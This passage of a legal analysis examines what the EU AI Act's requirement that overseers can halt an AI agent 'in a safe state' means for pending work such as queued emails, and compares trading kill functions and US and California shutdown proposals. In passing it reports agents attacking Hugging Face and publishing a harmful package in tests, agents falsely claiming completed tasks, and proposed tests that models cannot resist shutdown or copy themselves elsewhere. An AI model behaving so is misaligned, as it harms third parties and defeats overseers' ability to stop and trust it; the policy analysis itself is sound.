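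The aim in paragraph 2 of the European Commission's text is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both when people use the system as intended and when they misuse it in ways the provider could reasonably foresee. This is broader than IEC's definition of harm, because a wrong rejection can affect a fundamental right such as equal treatment. But it doesn't cover everything a company would want to prevent. A €900 payment to the wrong supplier, for example, probably doesn't endanger anyone's health, safety or fundamental rights.

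Paragraph 3 requires oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. An agent that sends rejections to job applicants itself therefore needs stronger controls than one that drafts them for a recruiter to send. The provider can build measures into the system, where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. It must identify these measures before the system reaches the market, so it can't leave the deployer to work out how to stop the agent.

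For the recruitment agent, the software firm could build in a stop flag, a register of pending work and code that cancels scheduled emails. But only the company can revoke the credentials it issued or give a recruiter her own access to the mail queue. The firm should tell the company to do both.

Under points (a) to (c) of paragraph 4, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand and monitor it, stay aware of the tendency to trust its output too readily, and interpret that output correctly. A stop button depends on all of these abilities, because a recruiter who sees nothing odd in 24 rejections has no reason to press it.

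Under point (d), overseers must be able to decide not to use the system, or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. The recruiter could ignore a score, replace it with her own, or put a rejected applicant back under consideration.

Point (e) requires that overseers be able to intervene in the system's operation, or interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. A provider has to cover both points, because stopping the agent only prevents further rejections, and the 14 already sent have to be reversed separately.

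All of paragraph 4 applies "as appropriate and proportionate". A program that ranks CVs only when asked may need little more than a way to close it, since nothing continues afterwards. An agent that schedules emails and starts scripts needs much more, and a provider could hardly cite proportionality to justify selling one with no stop at all.

### Where "safe state" came from

The Commission's 2021 proposal included a stop button but no requirement for a safe state. The European Parliament added that requirement in Amendment 319, along with an exception that was left out of the final Act.

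| Version | What the stop has to do | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, 2021 | Interrupt the system | None |
| Parliament's amendments, 2023 | Let it "come to a halt in a safe state" | If intervening would increase the risks or harm performance, given the recognised state of the art |
| Final Act, 2024 | The same as in Parliament's version | None |

According to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* summary, members adopted the amendments as a package by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. Because the vote covered the whole package, it shows broad support for the amendments overall but not what members thought about stop buttons.

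The part of the exception about risk made some sense, as the case of the half-replaced fire alarm shows, but the part about performance was far too broad. Any stop harms performance in the ordinary sense, since a stopped recruitment agent processes no applications. A provider could therefore have used that part to excuse almost any missing stop button.

Without the exception, one could argue that a provider must always offer a stop, even where stopping is dangerous. One could also argue that "as appropriate and proportionate" has the same effect as the exception and lets the provider omit the stop. The best reading is probably between these two. The Act requires a halt in a safe state, so if an immediate stop would be dangerous, the provider should design a different stop. The agent in the fire-alarm example could finish connecting the new alarm before it stops, or hand the job to a technician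 who is already there.

Parliament also wanted oversight to protect the environment and to allow a thorough investigation after an incident, but neither addition is in the final article. The final text did keep Parliament's word "proportionate", where the Commission had proposed only "as appropriate to the circumstances". Parliament's amendments therefore made the stop requirement stricter, but also gave providers more room to argue about how much they must do to meet it.

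### What the Act says about stopping

The Act doesn't define "safe state", and the 2026 amendments didn't add a definition. An overseer or a court would have to work out the meaning from the article's aim, perhaps with help from the engineering definitions. The article also doesn't specify how much of the world outside the agent has to be safe, since it refers only to "the system" coming to a halt.

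The Act's introductory recitals aren't binding by themselves, but courts use them to interpret the articles. The Future of Life Institute's *Recital 73* page reproduces the recital on human oversight, which calls for systems, where appropriate, to have built-in limits they can't override and to respond to their human operator. It also calls for mechanisms that help overseers decide "if, when and how" to intervene, or to stop the system if it isn't working as intended.

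A typed request to the model is a poor fit for the first of these, because the model may carry on regardless. A flag that the harness checks fits better, provided the agent can't edit the harness or the flag.

The recital's wording on informed decisions supports showing more on the screen than a stop button. Before the recruiter presses it, she should be able to see that ten emails are due at 18:00 and whether the button will cancel them. If it won't, she needs to know who can cancel them.

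### Which agents have to comply

Article 14 applies to an agent only if the agent is high-risk, according to the European Commission's FAQ. An agent can be high-risk because its purpose is listed in Annex III, or because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, that needs an outside safety assessment.

Nannini and colleagues argue that an agent's legal position depends on the field it works in, what it does to outside systems and whose rights it affects. Its internal design matters much less, because most agents are built similarly. They sort common types of agent as follows.

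| Agent | Typical work | High-risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Screening CVs, ranking candidates, scheduling interviews | Yes, under Annex III, point 4(a) |
| Coding | Writing and testing code, deploying it to a test server | Not for this work |
| Bookkeeping | Checking invoices, triggering payments, reconciling accounts | Only if it bears on creditworthiness |
| Customer service | Answering questions, changing orders, paying refunds | Only if it feeds into credit or insurance decisions |
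| Sales | Contacting customers, scheduling meetings, running adverts | Not for this work |

Article 6(3) of the Act exempts some systems on the Annex III list from high-risk status because they pose no significant risk, such as those that do only a narrow procedural task. An agent that books interview rooms after a recruiter has picked the candidates might be exempt. The recruitment agent in the example can't be, because it scores people on their personal data. The Act calls this profiling, and a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk.

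A customer can also make an agent high-risk by changing its purpose. Under Article 25, a company that does this takes on the provider's duties. If the company had bought a general office agent and the recruiter told it to screen the 40 applications, the company would have to give its own staff a way to stop the agent safely, even though somebody else wrote the software.

Under the version of Article 25 on the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page, the original seller must hand over documentation, explain known ways the system fails and give access for testing. The seller has no such duty if it clearly specified that customers were not to turn the system into a high-risk one. A company should therefore check the seller's terms before it gives a general agent a high-risk job. Without the seller's help, the company may be unable to find out what the agent leaves running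 after a stop.

The uses listed in Annex III only loosely match those where a bad stop would be dangerous. A bookkeeping agent that can pay €50,000 to a fraudster usually falls outside Article 14, while a recruitment agent that only ranks CVs falls inside it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face and the one that put a harmful package on PyPI were in security tests, which Annex III doesn't list. The Act singles out uses that affect people's rights and safety, so an agent's power to act on other systems isn't enough by itself to bring it under Article 14.

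Other parts of the Act may apply to agents outside the high-risk class. The Commission's answers mention the bans on harmful manipulation and the duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI system. Companies that make the most capable general-purpose models must also manage the risks of those models, including those from the models' ability to act autonomously. None of these rules entitles the user of an ordinary coding agent to a stop button that halts it in a safe state.

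### When the duty starts

Article 14 was due to apply from August 2026 to systems listed in Annex III and from August 2027 to those in regulated products. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments to the Act, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Its introduction attributes the change to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities, which had made compliance harder than expected. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026 and did not change Article 14's wording.

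Article 14 applies to a high-risk system put on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly after that date. A recruitment agent that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore stay exempt for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

Few agents stay the same for long. Replacing an agent's underlying model may well count as a significant change, because it can alter how the agent scores applicants and how it responds to a stop. Nannini and colleagues note that when an agent's behaviour drifts during use, it is hard to decide when the drift amounts to a substantial modification. They conclude that a high-risk agent with untraceable drift can't currently meet the Act's requirements.

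The amendments also changed which products Article 14 covers. They moved machinery to a part of Annex I where most of the Act, including Article 14, doesn't apply directly, so the EU's machinery regulation governs the AI in a factory robot instead. This is odd because Article 14 deals with safe states, which machine builders have used for decades. For other regulated products, the Commission can limit Article 14 where existing law gives equal protection, and it has until 2 August 2027 to specify those cases.

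Once the duty applies, which authority supervises an agent will depend partly on who made the model. If a company sells a recruitment agent built on its own general-purpose model, the Commission's AI Office will supervise the agent. If a recruitment software firm builds the agent on another company's model, a national authority normally will. Under Article 99, a provider that breaks the rules for high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the maximum is the lower of the two.

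### The draft standard on human oversight

European standards bodies are writing technical standards to make the Act's requirements more concrete. Providers don't have to follow them. But once the Commission has published a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, a system that follows the standard is presumed to meet the requirements it covers.

*AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from the German standards body DIN, is the German edition of prEN 18229-3, the draft standard on human oversight. Human oversight was previously covered in the same draft as logging and transparency. DIN published the draft on 7 August 2026, with a public comment period until 7 October. The table of contents is free, and the full draft costs from €105.20.

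The table of contents lists separate clauses for "Disregard", "Override", "Reverse" and "Safe state transition". The first three match point (d) of Article 14(4) and the last matches point (e). This supports the view that reversing an output and halting safely are separate functions, and that a provider has to supply both. The clause on the safe state is at most about a page long, because it begins on page 23 and the next topic begins on page 24.

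Several other headings concern problems with stopping agents. One is "Reaction timeframe". The recruiter had 40 minutes to cancel the ten emails, but an instant bank transfer leaves only seconds. Another, "Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention", could well describe the transfer. If no person can act in time, the protection has to be in place before the agent acts, for example as a payment limit or a delay. The headings don't show whether the draft requires either.

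The draft also has clauses on when a provider may rely on measures that the deployer carries out, and on how much risk may remain when the provider does so. These could matter a great deal for agents, because a provider may be tempted to address everything outside its own software with instructions in the manual, such as telling the deployer to check the mail queue.

According to BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework* page, the same draft is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, and it isn't specific to any sector. So even with a good clause on safe states, the provider of a recruitment agent will have to work out what is safe for job applicants.

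Nannini and colleagues report that, before this draft came out, the Future Society, a think tank, concluded that the standards then in preparation "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". The standards bodies had aimed to finish by the end of 2026, but comments on human oversight will come in until October, which leaves little time to deal with any serious objections.

### Official guidance so far

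There is little official guidance on stopping agents. Nannini and colleagues found that, as of early 2026, the AI Office had published nothing specifically on agents or their use of tools. In the answers mentioned above, the Commission describes its thinking about agents as "only preliminary". It adds that the AI Office is monitoring agents and has asked for bids from outside experts to evaluate their safety and security.

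Spain's AI supervisory agency has published a non-binding guide to Article 14 (AESIA, 2025). The guide treats points (d) and (e) as the requirements that determine how much human oversight a system actually has. It reads point (e) as requiring a mechanism for deactivating the system, a procedure for doing so, or both. Its commentary on that point doesn't explain what would make the resulting state safe.

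Deactivating a system isn't always enough. AESIA's guide uses a smart insulin pump as an example. Switching the pump off may be right if it is giving too much insulin, but a patient who depends on it will soon need insulin from somewhere else. A safe stop procedure would have to keep the patient supplied, perhaps by returning the pump to a fixed dose that a doctor has set or by alerting someone who can give an injection.

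The Act requires the Commission to write guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, including Article 14, but sets no deadline. By 1 August 2027, the Commission must also issue separate guidelines on how parts of the Act fit with product-safety laws. Providers of new recruitment agents will have to comply with Article 14 four months after that date.

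## Whether the Act's safe halt covers effects outside the system

Those providers have to decide how far their duty extends. When the recruiter presses stop, the ten scheduled rejections are in another company's mail queue. On a narrow reading of Article 14(4)(e), only the agent has to halt safely, so the queue doesn't matter. On a wide reading, the state isn't safe while anything the agent has caused can still do harm. A middle reading covers anything the agent has started that somebody can still cancel.

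The three labels are new. The arguments for each reading start from the text of the Act and are also new, except for those that come from Nannini and colleagues.

### The narrow reading

Under point (e), "the system" comes to a halt. Article 3(1) defines an AI system partly by its outputs, such as content or decisions, which "can influence physical or virtual environments". A company calendar is one such virtual environment. The environment a system acts on is separate from the system, and a queue on a mail company's server is clearly not part of the recruitment agent.

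The structure of paragraph 4 supports this. Point (d) separately lets overseers reverse an output. If a safe halt also had to deal with the agent's effects, the two points would overlap, and lawmakers would have had less reason to write both.

The narrow reading is also fairer to providers. A software firm finishes its product before selling it and may never learn which mail service a customer connects. It would be harsh to fine the firm up to €15 million for what happens on a server it neither chose nor controls, especially under a phrase that doesn't mention other systems.

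Applicants would still have protection under this reading, so a court would not need to interpret "safe state" more broadly to protect them. Article 9 requires the provider to assess and reduce risks to their rights, Article 26 requires the deployer to monitor the system, and data protection law can entitle them to a human review.

A safe halt would still require more than switching the system off. The harness would have to save its records and end the scoring script, and nothing could be allowed to relaunch it. Physical systems would have to meet further requirements, since a surgical robot, for example, can't halt safely by letting go of its instrument.

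But the surgical robot also shows the weakness of the narrow reading. Letting go is dangerous because a patient is under the instrument, so even for a machine, nobody can judge whether its state is safe without looking at what surrounds it.

### The wide reading

The points in paragraph 4 are expressly meant to implement the earlier paragraphs, including paragraph 2's aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A stop that lets ten unfair rejections go out does little to achieve that aim. EU courts interpret a provision by its context and purpose as well as its wording, and they avoid readings that leave words without effect.

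On the narrow reading, "safe" would add almost nothing for much of the Annex III list. Programs that rank job applicants, score borrowers or grade exams have no moving parts and harm people only through their outputs. For these programs, a safe state would be little more than being off, and the Commission's proposal already had a stop button when Parliament added the safe state.

Supporters of the wide reading can also cite Article 3(1), whose definition of an AI system includes the power to influence surroundings. They could argue that a system's state therefore includes any influence it is still having. This argument is weaker than the one from purpose, because the same sentence treats the surroundings as separate from the system.

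A better argument is that providers could easily evade the narrow reading. Suppose two recruitment agents each have ten rejection emails due at 18:00. One keeps them in an outbox inside its harness, and the other hands them to a mail service straight away. The narrow reading would require only the first provider to deal with the emails when the agent stops, even though the second provider's design is riskier. Providers would then have a reason to hand work over as early as possible.

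Taken literally, however, the wide reading is as strict as ISO/IEC's definition of a safe state. No stop could meet that definition once the 14 rejection emails had gone out. If those emails made the halt unlawful, no provider could sell a high-risk agent that sends messages without risking a breach of the Act.

A more moderate version would require only that the risk of further harm be acceptable, as in the IEC's definition. But the provider might still be responsible for what strangers do later, such as a recruitment agency dropping an applicant from its lists because she forwarded the rejection.

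### The middle reading

On the middle reading, a safe halt covers effects that the system has set in motion and someone can still prevent, with means the provider could reasonably have built or told the deployer to have ready. It doesn't cover completed effects or other people's responses to them.

This separates points (d) and (e) of paragraph 4 fairly clearly. Cancelling a scheduled email is part of the halt under point (e) because it prevents an effect, while withdrawing a delivered rejection falls under point (d) because it reverses one. Applicant no. 22 is a harder case because the panel is already booked. But the stop caused the mismatch between the calendar and the record, so dealing with it should count as part of halting safely.

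Article 9 offers the best support. It requires the provider to reduce risks to an acceptable level, first through design as far as technically feasible, and then through controls and information for the deployer. Article 9(3) limits this to risks that the system's design or adequate technical information can reasonably reduce or remove. For example, a provider can build in a way to cancel queued emails but can't control how an applicant reacts to an email. This limit is almost the same as the one in the middle reading, although a court wouldn't have to carry it over from one article to the other.

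Article 15(4) gives a little support to the view that a safe halt covers effects outside the system. It requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those in their environment and those that arise from interaction with other systems. It mentions backup and fail-safe plans as one way to achieve this. So lawmakers expected providers to think about connected systems. But a system can cope well with faults without cleaning up anything after a stop.

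Nannini and colleagues argue that Article 14 requires measures that work in real time if the provider's risk assessment finds that only reviewing an agent's irreversible actions afterwards would leave an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Their examples are confirmation prompts before high-impact actions, undo functions where technically feasible, and limits on automation that the deployer can adjust.

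They base this on Article 14 in general, not on the words "safe state". Still, their examples of irreversible actions include emails to third parties and financial transactions. If the article can require an undo function for actions like these, it is hard to argue that it excludes effects on outside systems.

The test has to be what a reasonable design could have called back. Otherwise, a provider could avoid the duty by choosing a mail tool with no cancel function, even though it could have used a different tool or kept the emails in its own outbox.

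The boundary also moves with time. At 17:20 the ten emails can still be cancelled, but only until 18:00. A provider with a slow stop procedure would therefore seem to have less to call back. To prevent this, a court would have to count the effects that were still avoidable when the overseer pressed the button. Under that test, a procedure that takes 45 minutes to cancel emails due in 40 would fail.

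The middle reading is probably the best of the three, because it gives "safe" a real meaning without requiring the impossible. But it is also the furthest from the wording, since point (e) doesn't mention calling anything back. A court that gave most weight to the text could easily prefer the narrow reading.

A provider can prepare for the middle reading by extending an inventory it needs anyway. Nannini and colleagues conclude that the provider's basic task is an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. For a safe halt, the inventory should also record who can cancel each action and by when. The entry for "send rejection" might list the mail service, the applicant, the harness or the recruiter as the one who can cancel, and the scheduled sending time as the deadline.

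They also want the provider to document the consequences of *not* performing an action, including how urgent the action is. In the fire-alarm example, this documentation would have shown when the agent must not stop.

### Provider, deployer and outside service

Whichever reading is right, some of the work falls to the deployer. Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions for using the system, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and monitor the system's operation. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

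Suspending use doesn't cancel emails already in a mail queue, so the deployer's duty to clean up depends heavily on the provider's instructions. If the instructions require checking the queue after every stop, the deployer has to do so. If they don't mention the queue, Article 26 contains no clear duty to check it, and the provider is mainly at fault.

The Act doesn't impose duties on a mail company merely because an agent uses its service. But when a provider builds a supplier's tools or services into a high-risk system, Article 25(4) requires the two to agree in writing on the technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. Most free and open-source tools offered to the public are exempt. If the software firm includes a mail service in the agent it supplies, the firm can ask for a cancel function in that agreement.

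If the company connects its own mail account instead, the mail provider probably isn't the software firm's supplier. The software firm can then only state in its instructions that the agent needs a mail service that can cancel scheduled emails, and make the agent refuse to schedule emails through one that can't.

The table applies the three readings to what the recruiter found at 17:20.

| Item | Narrow | Middle | Wide | Who would have to act |
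|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's loop | Covered | Covered | Covered | The provider builds the stop, and the deployer uses it |
| The script scoring nos. 34 to 40 | Covered | Covered | Covered | The provider builds a way to end it. The deployer's IT staff check that it has ended |
| The ten emails due at 18:00 | Not covered | Covered | Covered | The provider builds the cancellation or explains how to do it. The deployer checks the queue. The mail service has to carry out the request |
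| The booking request for no. 23 | Not covered | Covered while somebody can still prevent the booking | Covered | The provider makes the harness log the outcome as unknown. The deployer looks in the calendar. The calendar service has to answer |
| No. 22, with a panel but no updated record | Not covered | Covered, because the stop caused the mismatch | Covered | The provider makes the harness report it, and the recruiter decides |
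| The seven interviews already arranged | Not covered | Not covered, but point (d) applies | Covered | The deployer reviews them |
| The 14 rejections already sent | Not covered | Not covered, but point (d) and data protection law apply | Covered, as far as repair is possible | The deployer writes to the applicants and reviews their applications |

The ten emails matter most, because the narrow reading gives a different answer about them from the other two and there is still time to act. All three readings agree about the script, at least if it counts as part of the system. A provider might argue that it doesn't, because the agent wrote it during use and it was never in the product. That argument would be weak, because the provider sold an agent that writes and runs scripts.

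The narrow reading would be worst for the person who presses the stop button. Nannini and colleagues cite a legal analysis by Fink, who warns that human overseers may become a "liability sponge", blamed for failures they could not realistically have prevented. Under it, the recruiter could press a button that meets every legal requirement, see "stopped" on the screen, and still have to explain ten wrong rejections that evening.

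Whoever cleans up also needs evidence from outside the agent. Nannini and colleagues report that some deployed agents tested by Shapira and colleagues claimed to have completed a task when the underlying system showed otherwise.

### A kill function for unexecuted orders

EU financial law has a more exact rule for a similar problem. Under Article 12 of Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which has applied since 2018, an investment firm that trades by algorithm must be able, as an emergency measure, to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at every trading venue it is connected to. The regulation calls this "kill functionality". The firm must also be able to identify which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order.

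Suppose a faulty program has ordered 500 shares and bought 300 of them when somebody uses the kill function. The firm can cancel the order for the other 200, but it still owns the 300. If it doesn't want them, it has to sell them at whatever price it can get.

This is close to the middle reading. The duty covers orders already in another organisation's computer, but not completed trades. The example also shows that such a duty is reasonable to impose on a firm, although two features of financial markets make this one easier to meet.

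First, an exchange records exactly when it executes an order, so everyone knows which orders the firm can still cancel. An agent's actions have no single cutoff like this, since emails and payments become final at different points.

Second, the exchange has duties too. A related regulation, 2017/584, requires trading venues to be able to cancel a member's orders when the member requests it and is technically unable to cancel them itself. The AI Act has no such rule for mail or calendar services. If IT has killed the recruitment agent and lost its register, the mail company has no duty under the Act to find and cancel the ten emails.

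The trading rule doesn't guarantee a safe result, however. Firms often buy one thing and sell another to balance the risk. If the purchase has gone through and the kill function cancels the sale, the firm may be more exposed to a fall in prices than before. Article 12 specifies what the firm must be able to cancel, but not what condition the firm should be in afterwards. Article 14 of the AI Act, by contrast, requires a safe condition but doesn't specify what the overseer must be able to cancel.

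### American proposals to shut down models

American proposals mostly concern the developers of the largest models. In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required certain developers to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown", according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. The bill's final version defined a full shutdown as stopping both the training of a covered model and the operation of that model and any versions of it, as far as the developer controls them. A developer could have met that definition even if thousands of its customers' agents had left emails in queues.

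The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would have the Secretary of Homeland Security require covered companies to maintain the technical ability to do four things. In the sponsor's text of 13 July, these are to "stop inference" (stop running the model to produce outputs), "terminate user access", suspend access for particular accounts, users or patterns of use, and "shut down such technology".

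The text doesn't define "shut down" or mention work that an agent has already passed to other services. Its definition of an AI system includes software and tools that operate autonomously by using AI, so a shutdown order might cover a developer's own agents as well as the model. Within 180 days, the Secretary would also have to publish voluntary standards for shutting down such systems, and these could address pending work.

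Other parts of the bill do concern the state that a shutdown leaves. When writing the rules, the Secretary would have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, as well as milder measures such as slowing a system down, disabling one of its capabilities or moving an operation that depends on it to a backup. After an emergency order, the company would have to preserve the model and its operating data, notify users as far as practicable of how the order might affect them, and confirm that it had complied. The government would then verify compliance by audit, inspection or other means.

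The notice to users matters even for companies that had no part in developing the model. The recruitment company is much too small for the bill to cover, but its agent may run on a covered model. If the government ordered the developer to stop inference at 17:20, the agent would lose the model without anyone at the company having stopped it, perhaps partway through processing an applicant, and the ten emails would still go out at 18:00. Providers should therefore treat the sudden loss of the model as a foreseeable kind of stop and write clean-up code that works without the model.

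According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill was with the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November 2026, and Lieu wanted it passed before the end of the current Congress. He and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, had introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The bill might not have covered that attack, because its emergency power applies only to incidents outside structured testing, and the attack began in an internal test with an unreleased model.

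### The outcome of California's order

Newsom returned to the idea of a shutdown in an executive order on 18 September 2026. The order gave state officials and outside experts until 16 November to recommend changes to the law, but it didn't require companies to install a kill switch.

The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) says that companies would have to develop verified protocols for shutting down their models, and that the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that developers of large systems would have to demonstrate that they can shut them down. That is a stronger requirement than having a plan. Its value depends on what the demonstration measures, because a system can appear to have stopped while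 its programs keep running, as ConnectOnion's stop button showed.

The report behind these recommendations calls for more to be stopped than SB 1047 does. According to the Arabic newspaper Al Bayan's article *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, the protocols include stopping training, disabling autonomous agents and restricting access, in coordination with cloud providers. Independent bodies would test the protocols regularly, partly to make sure a model can't resist a shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. The report concedes that models already running on independent outside servers are hard to disable.

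Disabling agents is an improvement on switching off a model, but the protocols would need to cover a disabled agent's pending work too.

The proposal would also require officials to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and to lift the order once the danger has passed, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report by the Anadolu news agency. A developer could challenge an order in court, but the order would take effect immediately. After each order, the state's emergency office would investigate and update its safety guidance.

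None of this was law in late November. The recommendations need legislation, and California had no power to order such a shutdown. Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that Newsom's administration had drafted a bill and that the governor wanted lawmakers to pass it within 30 days, before he left office.

### Drafting a clearer rule

These rules have different purposes, so a law meant to prevent catastrophes isn't flawed because it doesn't mention rejection emails. But the rules do show that whether a halt covers effects outside the system depends heavily on what the rule requires someone to stop.

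| Rule | What has to stop | Work already passed to other systems | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU trading regulation, Article 12 | Unexecuted orders | The firm must be able to cancel it | Applies |
| California's SB 1047 | Training, and models under the developer's control | Outside the definition of a full shutdown | Vetoed in 2024 |
| US AI Kill Switch Act | Inference, user access and "such technology" | Not mentioned | In a House committee |
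| EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | "The system", in a safe state | Depends on the reading | Applies from December 2027 to systems listed in Annex III |

Only the rule that explicitly mentions pending work leaves no doubt about it. A standard or guideline under the AI Act could be equally explicit for agents. One possible wording is: "Overseers must be able to prevent every effect that the system has started and that has not yet occurred, where this is technically feasible and does not increase the risk, and must receive a list of those they cannot prevent."

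The exception for increased risk is meant for cases like the vaccine refrigerators. Someone would also have to define when an effect has occurred for each type of agent, as the exchange does for trades. For a recruitment agent, the definition would take a few lines covering emails, bookings and changes to records.

### Questions for a court or regulator

Because Article 14 doesn't apply yet, no authority can have fined a provider for failing to ensure a safe halt. The first dispute may well be about whether a safe halt covers tasks queued on another company's server. If it does, a court may have to decide whether the provider must build a way to cancel the queued tasks into its product or can leave this to an instruction in the manual.

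Suppose the harness sends the cancellation and the recruiter checks the queue, as they should, but the mail service sends the emails anyway because of a fault of its own. On the middle reading, the provider has probably complied, since it built what it reasonably could, but on the wide reading the halt still wasn't safe. The company might have a contract claim against the mail service, but that wouldn't help the ten applicants.

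It is also unclear whether "safe" covers financial harm or only harm to health, safety and fundamental rights, as the aim in paragraph 2 suggests. If the recruitment agent also paid travel costs and the stop left a duplicate payment pending, that payment might fall outside Article 14 even on the wide reading.

A provider that has to decide before this is settled should build for the middle reading, which also satisfies the narrow one. For the recruitment agent, the extra work is modest if the harness already keeps a register. When somebody presses stop, the harness has to cancel each scheduled email and show the recruiter any cancellation the mail service hasn't confirmed.
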